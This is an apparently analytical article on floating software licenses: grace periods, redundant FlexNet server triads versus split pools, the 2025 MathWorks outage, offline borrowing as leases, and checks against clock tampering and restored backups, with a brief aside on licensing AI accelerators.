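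A sleeping laptop doesn't send heartbeats or try to reconnect, so even when the publisher has chosen sensible timeouts, the server may free the laptop's license hours before the application detects a problem. The engineer can then open the lid and keep working until the next heartbeat.

### What applications do without a server

Many publishers let their applications run for much longer than nine minutes. Autodesk's *Lost License Behavior* covers the 2016 edition of its Entertainment Creation Suite, which included the animation program Maya. The software detects the loss within two minutes and then tries to recover the license for two hours. After that, on Windows, it warns the user to save their work. Clicking OK starts a 10-minute grace period, after which the program offers to save the file and then closes.

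If the program is busy, for example rendering a film sequence, the warning appears only when it has finished, so a long render can run well past the two hours. Autodesk's *Losing connection to the license server*, from the Maya 2026 documentation, gives the same limits of 120 minutes and 10 minutes, so Autodesk seems to have kept them for a decade.

Two hours is also FlexNet's default for the server. If Autodesk uses that default, the server could lend the license to someone else during the 10 minutes while the first user is saving. Autodesk's design program Inventor allowed more overlap in its 2014 release. Autodesk's *License timeout* says that the server revokes the license of a disconnected computer. The program warns its user after 30 minutes and shuts down 90 minutes later, so a colleague could have been using the same license for much of that time.

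In Ansys Lumerical, the graphical interface and running simulations respond differently to losing the license server. The interface exchanges a heartbeat with the server every 5 to 10 minutes. If it loses the connection, it shows a countdown and works normally for 60 minutes, then becomes read-only. The engineer can't edit the project or save earlier changes until the connection returns. A running simulation has no 60-minute grace period and stops with a licensing error after several failed attempts to reach the server.

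In *What happens when you lose connection to an Ansys license server?*, Barnett (2023) reported similar results from tests of other Ansys programs in release 2022 R2. The programs worked for up to 60 minutes without a connection, and the server reclaimed their licenses after about two hours. Barnett had seen no noteworthy changes to this behavior between versions. Because the server waits at least an hour longer than the interface, an engineer who disconnects can't easily share a license with a colleague.

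Abaqus, whose jobs often run unattended for many hours, suspends a job that loses the license server instead of ending it. According to the 2016 guide, the job enters "suspended animation" and keeps trying to reconnect, by default indefinitely. The customer can set a time limit of at least 60 minutes. A suspended job does no work, so it doesn't matter much to the publisher if someone else uses the license in the meantime. The customer keeps the computation already done, but a job that loses its server on Friday night may still be waiting on Monday morning.

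MATLAB's limits are shorter. MathWorks' *What happens to my MATLAB session if I suddenly lose my connection* (2010, last revised May 2023) says that the program sends a heartbeat every 10 minutes. If a heartbeat fails, MATLAB shows a warning every 2 minutes for 20 minutes, so an engineer has at most about half an hour after losing the connection. MathWorks says the program then stays open but becomes unusable, although the warning says it will exit. If the engineer reaches the server through a VPN and the VPN disconnects, MATLAB may freeze within 10 minutes, before the warnings end.

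Publishers allow more time when stopping the software could do serious damage. Rockwell Automation sells software that runs factory equipment. Its *Network connectivity failure* says that all the company's products that affect running systems have a seven-day grace period, with a reminder every four hours. The license server gets the license back after two hours, so someone else could be using it for most of that week. The grace period also applies if there aren't enough licenses, so an eleventh user of a ten-license pool could start the program and run it for a week. Rockwell evidently prefers that to halting a production line. Its design software, which can't halt one, may have no grace period.

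A grace period also protects a user whose license is deliberately revoked. PTC's *Loss of Creo+ License* describes a design program that notifies the engineer immediately when the customer's administrator revokes a license, then allows 20 minutes to save work. The engineer has two hours if a network fault prevents the program from reaching the license server.

An engineer who expected to lose the license could presumably disconnect first and keep working for the full two hours, because the program would never receive the notice. The revocation delay, the longest a user can keep working after the issuer decides to revoke the license, would then be two hours instead of 20 minutes.

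## Redundant license servers and outages at the issuer

Grace periods let engineers keep working for a few minutes or hours after a license server fails, but then the solver closes. A company that can't accept that risk can run several servers, which FlexNet supports in two ways. In a triad, three servers act as one and lend from a single pool. In a split list, each server has its own license file and lends its own share of the licenses. Both protect against failures on the customer's side, but the company still depends on the publisher's systems for new license files.

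### Why a triad has three servers

A publisher could let a company install the same ten solver licenses on two servers, so that either could take over if the other failed. But if the administrator unplugged the cable between them, both servers would lend out all ten licenses, and twenty engineers could work at once. Heartbeats between the servers can't prevent this, because they stop arriving whether the other server has crashed or the cable is unplugged.

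Revenera's *Three Server Requirement for a Redundant Server Configuration* gives this kind of cheating as the reason for FlexNet's design. A group of servers can lend licenses only if it contains more than half of all the servers, so cutting the network can't create two groups that both lend. If `licsrv1` loses contact with the other two servers, they keep lending and it stops. If all three lose contact with each other, nobody gets a license. A server outside the majority keeps running only to try to rejoin the others.

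Under this rule, adding a second server makes an outage more likely, because a majority of two is two and both machines would have to be running. Four servers would need three running, so they could survive only one failure, the same as a triad. FlexNet supports only triads for redundancy.

The customer sends the publisher the hostids of all three machines, and the publisher signs one license file that names them:

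```
SERVER licsrv1 3c52a1f09b7e 27000 PRIMARY_IS_MASTER HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL=20
SERVER licsrv2 3c52a1f0a214 27000
SERVER licsrv3 3c52a1f0b86d 27000
```

The same license file goes on every server. The administrator can edit the two keywords at the end of its first line. If any machine's hostid changes, the publisher must issue a new file, as with a single server, according to Revenera's *Configuring License Servers for Three-Server Redundancy*. Triads don't work with trusted storage.

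### Startup, the master and failover

The order of the lines makes `licsrv1` the primary server, `licsrv2` the secondary and `licsrv3` the tertiary. One server acts as the master, which lends all the licenses and writes the logs. According to Revenera's *Overview of Three-Server Redundancy*, each server starts by reading the license file and keeps trying to contact the others. Once two are communicating, they form a quorum and the master can begin lending. From then on, the servers exchange heartbeats.

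Publishers give different instructions for starting the three redundant servers. MathWorks' *What are redundant servers, how do I generate a license file* (2025) requires all three machines to be running when the administrator starts the license managers. Ansys' *Setting Up Redundant (Triad) Servers* requires only two, but warns that the servers may take up to five minutes to connect, after which the license manager stops trying. An older guide for Abaqus, Dassault Systèmes' *Redundant FLEXnet license server configurations*, tells the administrator to start all three within a minute of each other.

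The administrator should start the primary first, so that it becomes the master. If the secondary starts earlier, it becomes the master and keeps that role even after the primary joins, unless the license file contains the keyword `PRIMARY_IS_MASTER`. The tertiary never becomes the master. Ansys' instructions suggest that it can, but Revenera's *SERVER Lines*, from the current FlexNet administration guide, rules this out. The restriction doesn't make the triad less reliable, because any two servers include the primary or the secondary, and if both of those fail, the tertiary alone has no quorum.

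When `licsrv1` fails, `licsrv2` takes over as master. According to Revenera's *Comparing Redundant Server Setup With Three Independent Servers*, every application loses its connection to the old master and has to connect to the new one. The application finds the new master by trying the addresses in a list of the three servers. If the `PRIMARY_IS_MASTER` keyword is set, `licsrv1` becomes the master again when it comes back, so the applications may have to reconnect a second time. Without the keyword, `licsrv2` remains the master until it fails.

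Some of the old master's records don't move to the new one. Some applications let engineers queue for the next free license, and Revenera confirms that everyone in the queue loses their place at failover. Records of borrowed licenses stay on the server that lent them, which is why Revenera's *Does three server redundancy support the BORROW keyword* calls borrowing incompatible with triads. Each server keeps its own logs for the time it was master, so an administrator has to combine them to get a full usage history.

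### How long the servers wait for each other

The number after `HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL` determines how long a server waits for another server's heartbeat. The administration guide gives this formula:

**timeout = (3 × seconds) + (seconds − 1)**

The default value of 20 gives 60 + 19, or 79 seconds. The highest permitted value, 30, gives 119 seconds. In one support article, Revenera misprints the last term as (seconds × 1), which would make the default 80 seconds, but the article gives the result as 79.

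The maximum of 120 given in the article applies to the resulting timeout, not to the number in the file. If the number exceeds 30, the newer license server manager, `lmadmin`, reports an invalid configuration. The old Abaqus guide recommends 60, which would give a timeout of almost four minutes, so an administrator who copies that line into a current system should expect an error.

A server that loses contact with both other servers shuts down its vendor daemon when the timeout expires. An application with FlexNet's default settings tries to reconnect for five minutes, so it should normally find the new master before it stops trying.

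### From 88 hours down to 2.6

Suppose each server works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others. A single server is then down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. A triad works if all three servers are up, or if exactly two are. With *a* for the availability of one server, the probability is:

**a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702**

The triad is available 99.97% of the time, or down for about 2.6 hours a year. Two servers that both had to run would be down for 174 hours a year.

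Almost all of the remaining 2.6 hours comes from the majority rule. If any server could lend the pool by itself, licenses would be unavailable only when all three had failed, about 30 seconds a year. But a customer could then triple its pool by disconnecting the servers from one another, since each would lend the full pool.

An availability of 99% is not unusually low for a license server. According to the Institute of Science Tokyo's *[Failure Report] 2024-07-04* (2024), its MATLAB license server failed twice in five days and was down for about 106 hours, more than the 88 hours that 99% availability allows in a year. The second failure lasted from a Thursday afternoon until Monday. When the institute published the report, it was still looking for the cause but had already improved its detection of such outages. At Lund University in Sweden, a license server fault disrupted MATLAB for about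 two days in January 2025, according to LUNARC's *MATLAB availability restored* (2025).

A triad makes it more important to detect a failed server quickly, because engineers can keep working when one server fails and may not report anything. Until someone repairs that server, the company depends on both of the others to keep running.

### What the three servers have in common

The calculation is optimistic because the servers in a triad don't fail independently. Ansys' *Floating triad redundant license model overview* says they should be on the same local network and run the same operating system and version of the license manager. For its 2014 products, Autodesk required the servers to be on the same subnet and warned that a triad doesn't protect against network faults. Machines this close together probably share a power supply too. A bug in the license manager or a mistake in the license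 file would affect all three.

Even a reliable shared part can cause more downtime than everything else combined. If the three servers depend on one network switch that is down 0.1% of the time, the switch adds almost nine hours a year. That raises the triad's downtime from 2.6 hours to about 11, and a fourth or fifth server wouldn't prevent the switch's outages. Revenera and Ansys both warn administrators not to keep the license file on a shared file server, because all the license servers would fail if it did.

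Heavy network traffic can also stop a triad even when all three machines are working. According to Revenera's *Troubleshooting Tips and Limitations for Three-Server Redundancy*, the servers may miss heartbeats on a busy network and shut down their vendor daemons. Revenera recommends a higher `HEARTBEAT_INTERVAL`. Raising it from 20 to 30 gives a slow heartbeat another 40 seconds to arrive but delays the response to a real failure by the same amount. Revenera's *Redundant Server Triad Configuration Continuously Loses Connection* suggests giving a triad's network traffic a higher priority if the triad keeps disconnecting without an error message.

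Engineers' own license requests can also make redundant servers fail together. Revenera's *Three server redundancy (triad) failures* describes a customer who had suffered intermittent failures for years. The only measurement that matched them was the backlog of connections waiting for the license server manager, which filled up at about the times when the servers lost their quorum. Revenera attributed the failures to overload and advised the customer to serve fewer licenses from each triad, give the primary and secondary servers more CPUs, and cut the limit on open connections from 1,024 to the low hundreds. The assumption that servers fail independently is especially weak here, because the next master takes over the same load that overwhelmed the last one.

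It can be hard to tell overload from a network fault. In *lmgrd*, a question on Revenera's user forum, ColinR posted logs from a triad serving MATLAB licenses on 18 May 2026. At 3:20:08 the primary server logged a warning that it had reached its maximum number of connections. Its heartbeat to the tertiary timed out 63 seconds later, and the servers regained a quorum 8 seconds after that. But the primary had no more than about 300 connections open, so ColinR suspected the warning was misleading and a delay in the network or the server had caused the fault.

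Triads also take more work to run. Each license server manager in a triad can handle only one vendor daemon, so a company that wants a triad for each of five FlexNet publishers needs fifteen managers, five on each machine. The shutdown command used to stop the whole triad, even when an administrator wanted to stop only one server for maintenance. Revenera has since changed the command so that administrators choose which server to stop, according to its *Managing License Servers in a Three-Server Redundant Configuration*.

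### Splitting the pool between independent servers

Splitting the licenses between servers avoids the need for a majority. In an example from Revenera's *Redundancy Using the License Search Path*, a company has servers in Chicago and Tokyo, each with its own license file for five licenses. Computers in the United States try Chicago first and then Tokyo, while those in Japan try Tokyo first. If someone cuts the connection between the two cities, the company gets no extra licenses, because each server can still lend only its own five. The servers don't need to exchange heartbeats, and they can be on different continents, with separate networks and power.

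The drawback is that a failed server's licenses are unavailable until it comes back. The table compares a single server, a triad, and two servers that each hold half the pool, again assuming that each machine works 99% of the time and fails independently.

| Arrangement | Whole pool available | Only half available | No licenses available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One server | 99% of the time | Never | 88 hours a year |
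| Triad | 99.97% | Never | 2.6 hours a year |
| Two servers with half each | 98.01% | 173 hours a year | 53 minutes a year |

The split list is less likely than the triad to leave everyone without a license, but the company has only half its pool for about a week each year. That may not matter to a company that rarely uses more than half. The assumption that servers fail independently is also more realistic for servers in Chicago and Tokyo than for three machines on one subnet.

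With a split list, a request can also fail when a license is free. By default, an application that has obtained a license from one server must get all its later licenses from the same server, according to Revenera's *Limitations of Redundancy Using the License Search Path*. If an engineer gets a solver license from Chicago and then needs a mesher license, the request fails when Chicago has none left, even if Tokyo has three. Only the publisher can change this behavior. An engineer who joins a queue waits only for a license from the first server on the list.

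Publishers disagree about which arrangement is better. Ansys recommends independent servers and marks the triad as "not recommended", although its optics division considers triads suitable for large installations with experienced administrators. TotalView's *FNP License Three-Server Redundant Triad* prefers the triad in most cases. TotalView is a debugger for programs that run as many processes, and splitting the pool limits how many processes a customer can debug with one server's licenses. For a company whose engineers each need one or two licenses, Ansys' advice seems better, because the most likely failure removes only part of the pool and the servers have less in common.

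### The attack on MathWorks

Extra servers on the customer's network are no help when the company needs a new license file and the publisher's own systems have failed.

On Sunday 18 May 2025, ransomware disabled many of MathWorks' online services and some of the internal systems that its staff used. MathWorks has millions of users, and about 6,500 colleges and universities use its products, as Greig, in *MATLAB developer bringing systems back online following ransomware attack*, reported. The company disclosed the cause on 26 May. Its status page, MathWorks' *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025), gives the main stages of the recovery:

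| Date | What came back |
| --- | --- |
| 21 May | Signing in through an employer or university, and multi-factor authentication |
| 23 May | MATLAB Online and MATLAB Mobile |
| 28 May | Software downloads. In the License Center, viewing and activating licenses and managing users |
| 3 June | In the License Center, allocating products and adding license administrators |
| 5 June | The rest of the License Center |

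Administrators use the License Center website to activate licenses and generate files for their license servers, including triads. Customers could not activate licenses for ten days, and the site took 18 days to recover fully.

MATLAB kept working for many people during the outage. *MATLAB Website Service Interruption Notice*, from NTHU, a university in Taiwan, told users that they couldn't download, install or activate the program, but installed copies were not affected. It suggested using MATLAB in the campus computer labs. A FlexNet license server on a campus network could continue lending licenses from its existing license file, because it doesn't contact MathWorks to do so.

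At the University of Pittsburgh, however, people could not sign in to MATLAB until the afternoon of 21 May, according to Pitt IT's *Vendor Issue Affecting MATLAB Software* (2025). SciVision's *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025* (2025) reported that the outage affected users' ability to start MATLAB worldwide, and that for about five years the program had effectively required MathWorks' own license servers by default. These accounts are compatible with the Taiwanese notice if access depended on the type of license, so that people whose copy checked a local file or a campus server could work but people who had to sign in through MathWorks could not.

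Universities may have both concurrent and named-user licenses, so the share of users who lost access is unclear. It could be larger in a future outage. MathWorks has announced that campus-wide licenses will move from concurrent to named-user licensing in teaching labs where each user has a computer account. If those users have to sign in through MathWorks, the labs will no longer be protected from an outage there.

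The outage also affected people who could start MATLAB. *Some Thoughts on the Prolonged MATLAB Outage* (2025), a post on MathWorks' user forum, complained that many users could not open the online documentation or download support packages. Installing the documentation locally had been optional since release R2023a.

During those ten days, a redundant server would have helped with one problem, hardware failure. If the motherboard of a company's only license server had failed on 19 May, the company would probably have had to wait until 28 May for a file with the new hostid. A triad could have continued with its other two servers, provided neither of them also failed.

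The attack also made some customers wary of software that still worked. In its *Security Notice* (2025), the University of Prince Edward Island in Canada advised all staff and students to stop using MathWorks products until the university could confirm that they were safe. Tim Lueth, commenting on the forum post, feared that the attackers would replace MATLAB's installers with malicious ones. MathWorks later announced that its forensic investigation had found no reason for customers to block its software. Its *May 2025 Ransomware Incident* (2025) described a financially motivated attack by ordinary criminals and reported no activity by them after 18 May.

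### Activation services and shorter licenses

Many publishers don't run their own activation systems. Revenera's cloud service, FlexNet Operations, issues licenses for them, so a fault there can affect the customers of several publishers at once. On 9 August 2025, Revenera tested whether the service could switch to a backup site (Revenera, *Scheduled Maintenance*, 2025). Its device activation service failed on 25 September. According to Revenera's *Major outage* (2025), the company had found the cause, but the switch to backup systems was "complex and ongoing". Pingoru's *Revenera Outage History* (2026) lists another outage of the activation service on 13 October 2026, which lasted 3 hours and 35 minutes.

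The publisher may also depend on a supplier. Gurobi, which sells optimization software, offers a license service over the internet. When a fault in one region disrupted Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025, Gurobi's *AWS Operational Issue US-EAST-1 (N. Virginia)* (2025) listed that service as affected globally.

An outage of a few hours hardly matters to a company whose license file lasts a year, but it can stop a program that has to contact the publisher every day. If customers' expiry dates are spread evenly and everyone renews on the last day, a ten-day outage like the one at MathWorks would lock out about 3% of customers with one-year licenses, a third of those with 30-day licenses, and everyone with a seven-day license. Customers with longer licenses can protect themselves by renewing at least ten days early. Those with seven-day licenses can't do that unless the issuer provides the next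 one or two in advance.

The issuer of operating licenses for AI accelerators would face the same choice. With seven-day licenses, it could stop a smuggler's chips within a week of refusing to renew. But if an attack shut down its systems for ten days, every chip it licensed would stop, including those of innocent owners. Requiring several parties to sign each license would make it harder for one of them to misuse that power, but an outage at enough of them would also halt renewals. The issuer could provide several weeks of licenses in advance to keep chips running through an outage, but a smuggler's chips could also keep running for those weeks.

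## Borrowing a license for offline use

An engineer may need the crash solver for two weeks at a test site, on a laptop that can't reach `licsrv1`. If the publisher permits it, the engineer can borrow a license, which means checking it out for a fixed period and using it without the server. This leaves the office with nine of its ten licenses. The company can't take the borrowed license back early unless the laptop reconnects. If the laptop is lost, the company has to wait for the loan to expire before it can reuse the license, and a user it wants to cut off can keep running the solver until then.

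### From the keyword to the end date

Revenera's *License Borrowing with BORROW* describes the method for license files. A 15-day loan of the solver, starting at 9:00 on 1 June 2026, would go like this:

1. The publisher adds the keyword `BORROW` to the solver's FEATURE line before signing it. The customer can't add the keyword later.
2. On 1 June, with the laptop still on the company network, the engineer chooses the end date. Some applications have a menu for this. Otherwise the engineer runs the command `lmborrow simco 16-jun-2026 09:00`, which stores the date but doesn't borrow anything yet.
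3. The engineer starts the solver on the same laptop on the same day. The application checks out a license and writes a record of the loan on the laptop.
4. The engineer closes the solver and disconnects. The license server keeps the license checked out, so its log shows an OUT entry with no matching IN.
5. At the test site, the application relies on the local record each time it starts.
6. At 9:00 on 16 June, the local record stops authorizing the solver. The server separately returns the license to the pool.

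The laptop and the license server don't exchange a message when a loan expires, as Esri, the publisher of the mapping software ArcGIS, confirms in *A license borrowed in a time zone that is one day ahead* (2021). The server receives a signal only if the user returns the license manually.

The second and third steps can confuse engineers. Someone who sets the date on Friday but doesn't start the solver until Monday hasn't borrowed a license, and may not find out until they reach the test site. The stored date also applies to every borrowable license from the same vendor daemon, so an engineer who opens the mesher that afternoon may borrow one of its four licenses by accident. Flexera provides one command that prevents further borrowing and another that lists the current loans, even offline.

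A docking station can also interfere with borrowing because, according to Autodesk's *To borrow a license*, the loan depends on the address of the network adapter that the computer used when borrowing. An engineer who plans to leave the dock behind should therefore undock the laptop, reconnect it to the network and then borrow the license.

### How long, how many and who

The publisher can set the longest loan by adding a number of hours to the keyword, as in `BORROW=360`. The default is 168 hours, or one week. Intel used that limit for its compilers and other programming tools, and asked customers who wanted a longer loan to explain why. PTC's *License Borrowing* gives a range of 5 minutes to 10 days for the company's Modeler software. COMSOL's *How to Borrow and Return Licenses* gives a default maximum of one month, but the company disables borrowing by default on the licenses it sells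 for classes.

The administrator can add limits in the options file. In an example from Autodesk's *Configure License Borrowing with the Options File*, `MAX_BORROW_HOURS` limits loans to 360 hours, or 15 days. Autodesk lends only in whole days and rounds down, so a limit of 125 hours allows 120 hours, or 5 days.

Another setting, `BORROW_LOWWATER`, reserves licenses for the office. If the administrator sets it to 3, the server refuses new loans once only three licenses remain, so no more than seven of the ten solver licenses can be away at once. Without a reserve, ten engineers going to the same conference could take every license for two weeks. An idle timeout couldn't reclaim those licenses, because the laptops are disconnected from the server. The administrator can also use `EXCLUDE_BORROW` and `INCLUDE_BORROW` to control which users may borrow.

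Some publishers make only part of the pool borrowable. An engineer in the office may then take a borrowable license through an ordinary checkout, and the next person who tries to borrow gets an error that the license doesn't support borrowing. PTC recommends listing the borrowable licenses last in the license file so that the server issues them last.

To borrow a license while PTC's program is open, an engineer needs a second, unused license on the server, although the two merge afterwards. If none is free, the engineer has to close the program first, and a colleague may take the released license before the engineer can borrow it.

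### Returning a license early

If the crash tests finish a week early, the engineer can reconnect the laptop to the company network and run a return command, provided the publisher allows early returns. The server puts the license back in the pool at once.

The administrator can't return a borrowed license early from the server. Revenera's *Returning Borrowed License Early at the Server Side* says that the return has to start on the computer that borrowed it. The laptop's record is enough to run the solver without the server. If the server freed the license while that record still worked, a colleague could check it out and eleven people could use the solver at once. The laptop has to remove its record, and it can receive that instruction only from someone using it or over a network connection. If the engineer runs the return command while offline, it produces an error and the loan continues.

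Reconnecting the laptop isn't always enough to return a borrowed license. Revvity Signals, which publishes laboratory software, says a return can fail if someone renamed or reinstalled the license server while the laptop was disconnected. The license then usually stays locked until the loan expires.

Extending a loan also requires a connection. FlexNet doesn't let users renew a loan before it ends, and PTC tells users to return the license and borrow it again. An engineer whose tests overrun by a day can't extend the loan by calling the administrator from the test site.

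### A laptop lost on day 2

If the engineer loses the laptop on 3 June, two days into the 15-day loan, the server will keep the license checked out for the remaining 13 days. It can't distinguish a lost laptop from one that is still running the solver offline, and freeing the license while the laptop was still in use would let the company exceed its limit.

On Center Software, which sells software for estimating construction costs, lets users borrow a license for up to 30 days. Its *Borrowing a License* warns that if a user loses the computer, or its disk fails, the license is unavailable until the loan expires, and On Center cannot revoke or restore it. The company advises customers to have their staff borrow for the shortest time they need.

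An issuer that wanted to cut the user off would also have to wait 13 days. If the company dismissed the engineer on 3 June and the engineer kept the laptop, the administrator could refuse further loans, but the solver would still run until 16 June. The revocation delay is the worst-case wait, which is the full 15 days because the issuer could decide to cut the user off just after the loan began.

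The publisher may have to wait much longer than the administrator, because it doesn't run the license server. After the publisher decides to stop serving this customer, the server can keep making new loans until the license file expires on 31 December 2027. The issuer of operating licenses for AI accelerators could avoid this by signing every renewal itself. A disconnected accelerator would then stop when its current license ran out.

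Shorter loans reduce the delay but require more frequent renewals. The table shows this tradeoff for a laptop that needs a license all year. The average holds if the decision to revoke comes at a random time during a loan.

| Length of each loan | Loans needed per year | Longest revocation delay | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 365 | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 7 days | About 52 | 7 days | 3.5 days |
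| 15 days | About 24 | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| 30 days | About 12 | 30 days | 15 days |

### Leases in distributed computing

Computer scientists call this arrangement a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied a network of computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A lease guarantees a computer that, for a fixed time such as 10 seconds, nobody will change a file without its approval. During that time, the computer can read its copy without contacting the server. If someone else wants to change the file and the computer doesn't respond, the server waits until the lease expires.

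A short lease limits that wait, but the computer has to contact the server more often. If a computer reads a file *R* times per second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, leasing reduces the number of checks to this fraction of what it would be with no lease:

**1 / (1 + R × t)**

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on a real system. At that rate, a 10-second lease reduces the checks to 1 / 9.64, or about 10%. A 30-second lease would reduce them only a little further, to about 4%, and the wait could be up to three times as long. Gray and Cheriton concluded that about 10 seconds was a good choice. At that length, the server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than if the leases never expired.

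Software loans show the same diminishing returns. Extending loans from 1 day to 7 means 313 fewer loans a year but adds 6 days to the longest delay. Extending them from 7 days to 30 means only another 40 fewer loans and adds 23 days. But a company can't always choose the most efficient length. Gray and Cheriton's system treated a lost connection as a fault that the lease had to tolerate, whereas an engineer borrows a license to work without a connection, so the loan has to last at least as long as the trip.

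The server could also replace the lost laptop's license immediately instead of waiting, but then it couldn't prevent eleven people from using ten licenses at once. Gray and Cheriton describe a file system called Andrew that took a similar approach. It let a change go ahead even if it couldn't notify a computer that held a copy, so that computer might use outdated data for up to ten minutes.

### Restarts and triads

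A server that crashes must still honor its leases when it restarts. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it could either wait for the longest possible lease to expire before allowing any changes or keep a record of every lease on disk. They consider the record worthwhile only for leases that last much longer than a restart. Borrowed licenses last for days, and FlexNet's license server stores a record of them.

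The status display can show the wrong time remaining on a borrowed license after the server restarts. Revenera's *Why is remaining linger time in lmstat showing wrong whenever license server* explains that the countdown starts again from the beginning, although the server still returns the license at the right time. Rockwell Automation's *Inaccurate display of borrowed information* describes the same fault. If the server restarts on day 10 of a 15-day loan, the administrator may think the license will be away for another 15 days when only 5 remain.

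The record of a borrowed license stays on the server that lent it, so borrowing doesn't work with a triad, a group of three redundant servers. Suppose a company has ten licenses and two are on loan when the master server fails. The new master might treat those two as available and issue all ten to people in the office, so twelve people could work at once. Intel states this restriction only for its own triad configuration, but Revenera confirms that it applies to FlexNet in general.

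Autodesk's instructions nevertheless mention borrowing from a "redundant license server pool" and tell the administrator to restart the server after stopping the license manager. An administrator may therefore be able to lend licenses from such a pool, but Revenera's explanation gives no reason to expect a loan to survive a failover. A company that needs both backup servers and borrowing can split its licenses between independent servers, each of which records its own loans.

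### When the two clocks differ

The server and the laptop end the loan separately, but Revenera says their clocks don't need to agree. The server appears to count the loan as a length of time, since one status report shows 468 seconds remaining out of 480. The laptop compares the end date with its own clock. If that clock is three hours ahead throughout a 15-day loan, the engineer also used it to choose the end date, so both machines still measure 15 days. Gray and Cheriton likewise found that leases can work without synchronized clocks if the server sends a duration and the clocks run at nearly the same speed.

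Problems arise if one clock runs at the wrong speed or someone changes it during the loan. If the server's clock is too fast or the laptop's is too slow, the server frees the license while the engineer can still use it. The opposite errors only leave a license unused for a while. Gray and Cheriton therefore make the leaseholder stop early:

**leaseholder's term = server's term − message delay − allowance for clock error**

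This margin matters for a lease of 10 seconds, but a publisher can ignore it for a 15-day loan. A laptop clock that loses one second a day would extend that loan by only 15 seconds.

Time zones can make a loan end many hours earlier or later on the laptop than on the server. Esri reports that FlexNet doesn't record time zones, and that the license server returns expired ArcGIS loans at midnight local time. If an engineer in Auckland borrows a license from a server in Los Angeles until the end of 20 August, the loan ends on the laptop 19 hours before it ends on the server, and nobody can use the license in between. With the locations reversed, the server would presumably free the license 19 hours too soon, and two people could use it at once. Esri classifies the problem as a known limit rather than something it plans to fix.

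### Checking a clock that the owner controls

Gray and Cheriton allowed for clocks being wrong but assumed that nobody would falsify them. A software publisher can't assume that, because the laptop's owner can set its clock to any date. If the owner kept the date before 16 June, the local record would appear valid indefinitely, even after the server had lent the license to someone else.

Many licensing systems therefore store the latest time they have seen and compare it with the clock. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes one such check. The license manager reads the computer's clock when it starts and then keeps time independently, so changing the clock while the license manager is running doesn't affect the expiry date. When the license manager restarts, it compares the clock with the time it last recorded. If the clock is more than 24 hours behind,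 applications with time-limited licenses stop working until it catches up. The 24 hours allow for people who use the software in different time zones.

FlexNet has a similar check for trusted storage, also with a 24-hour allowance, but the publisher has to switch it on. Revenera's *How does Flex check backdating the computer in Trusted Storage* answers a publisher whose testers had set a computer's clock back two months, after which a trial license with 47 days left showed about 107.

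The software can use a stored time to establish only the earliest possible current date. If the laptop has been off for a week, the software can't determine from the stored time whether one day has passed or seven. A dongle with its own clock and battery can keep time while the computer is off.

FlexNet has also looked for signs that a clock was once set ahead. IBM's *License error*, written for software on Windows XP, explains that the license manager checked the dates of certain operating-system files. A future date suggested that the computer's clock had been set ahead and then set back.

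### False alarms

A file can have a future date for innocent reasons. IBM warns that it may have come from a user whose clock was wrong. Esri's *The System Clock has been set back to the past* (2020) also lists files from elsewhere as a cause, and notes that customers with permanent licenses can still start the software. On a network, according to IBM, the most likely cause of the error is a difference between the server's clock and those of the other computers. Companies therefore have a good reason to synchronize their clocks, even though borrowing doesn't require it.

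Correcting a wrong clock can trigger the software's check for a clock that has been set back. Haraldsson (2024), an Ansys user, had set a computer's clock forward, and the system corrected it automatically at the next restart. Ansys' software then would not run and displayed the message "System clock has been set back."

Revenera's *Clock Windback Detection with an FlexNet Embedded Client* explains why a clock that was ahead causes more trouble than one that was behind. If someone sets the clock back and then corrects it, the error should clear, because the correct time is later than the last stored time. But if a licensing operation runs while the clock is a year ahead, the system stores next year's date, and the software can remain blocked for a year after someone corrects the clock.

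The customer can avoid that wait by getting a new response from the license issuer that resets the stored time. Thales has a similar procedure in which the customer sends the publisher a file from the protection key and receives an update. Someone could carry these files to and from a disconnected computer, but the issuer then has to decide whether the customer made an honest mistake. The check offers little protection if the issuer resets the time for anyone who asks, but refusing locks out paying customers with faulty clocks.

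### Restoring an old copy

Every check on a stored time depends on the record being current. A computer's owner can copy its disk and later restore the old contents, as ordinary backup software does. The restored record may show an earlier time, a borrowed license the engineer has since returned, or a prepaid allowance the company has since used up. Encryption and signatures don't reveal the problem, because the old record is genuine.

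FlexNet can detect when someone restores an old copy of its trusted storage. According to Flexera's *Best Practices for Recovering Trusted Storage* (2011), FlexNet keeps a sequence number in the store and in one or more "anchors", places on the same machine that are hard to find or change. It updates every copy of the number whenever the store changes. Suppose the number is 40 when a company makes a backup, and three changes raise it to 43. If someone then restores only the store, it contains 40 while the anchors contain 43, and FlexNet stops trusting the licenses.

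This defense can also block legitimate customers. Flexera warns that antivirus and disk-encryption programs may overwrite the anchors or prevent FlexNet from reading them. On Windows and Mac computers, FlexNet uses two types of anchor so that one can repair a fault in the other. If a computer has repeated trouble, Flexera suggests that the publisher consider turning off some or all of the anchors there, which weakens the protection.

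Anchors work only if the owner restores only part of the machine. If the owner restores all of it, the anchors and the store both return to their old values and still match. A full restore is easiest on a virtual machine. Flexera notes that a publisher who tests licensing on one can easily return it to a snapshot from before the anchors existed.

Some systems check directly for a restored snapshot. Wilson, in *Trusted storage binding change detected*, describes license servers for the simulation software FlexSim that run on virtual machines. They check every 90 seconds whether someone has restored a live snapshot, which includes the machine's memory as well as its disk. If so, the vendor daemon shuts down, and engineers can't get licenses until the administrator restarts it, which restores full service. Wilson says the shutdown protects the stored licenses. The virtualization software may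 help a license server detect a restored snapshot, but the customer controls that software too.

On Center avoids part of the problem by not offering borrowing on virtual machines. It doesn't say why, but a copy of a virtual machine could include a working copy of the borrowed license. A physical laptop's disk is harder to copy without disturbing anything, though far from impossible.

Checking whether a record is current requires some memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro showed in *How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage* (2000) that a small amount of such memory can protect a much larger database. Their system keeps a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, in trusted storage. (Here the term means storage that an attacker can't alter, not FlexNet's encrypted file.) If someone replaces the database with an old copy,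 its hash no longer matches the one in trusted storage.

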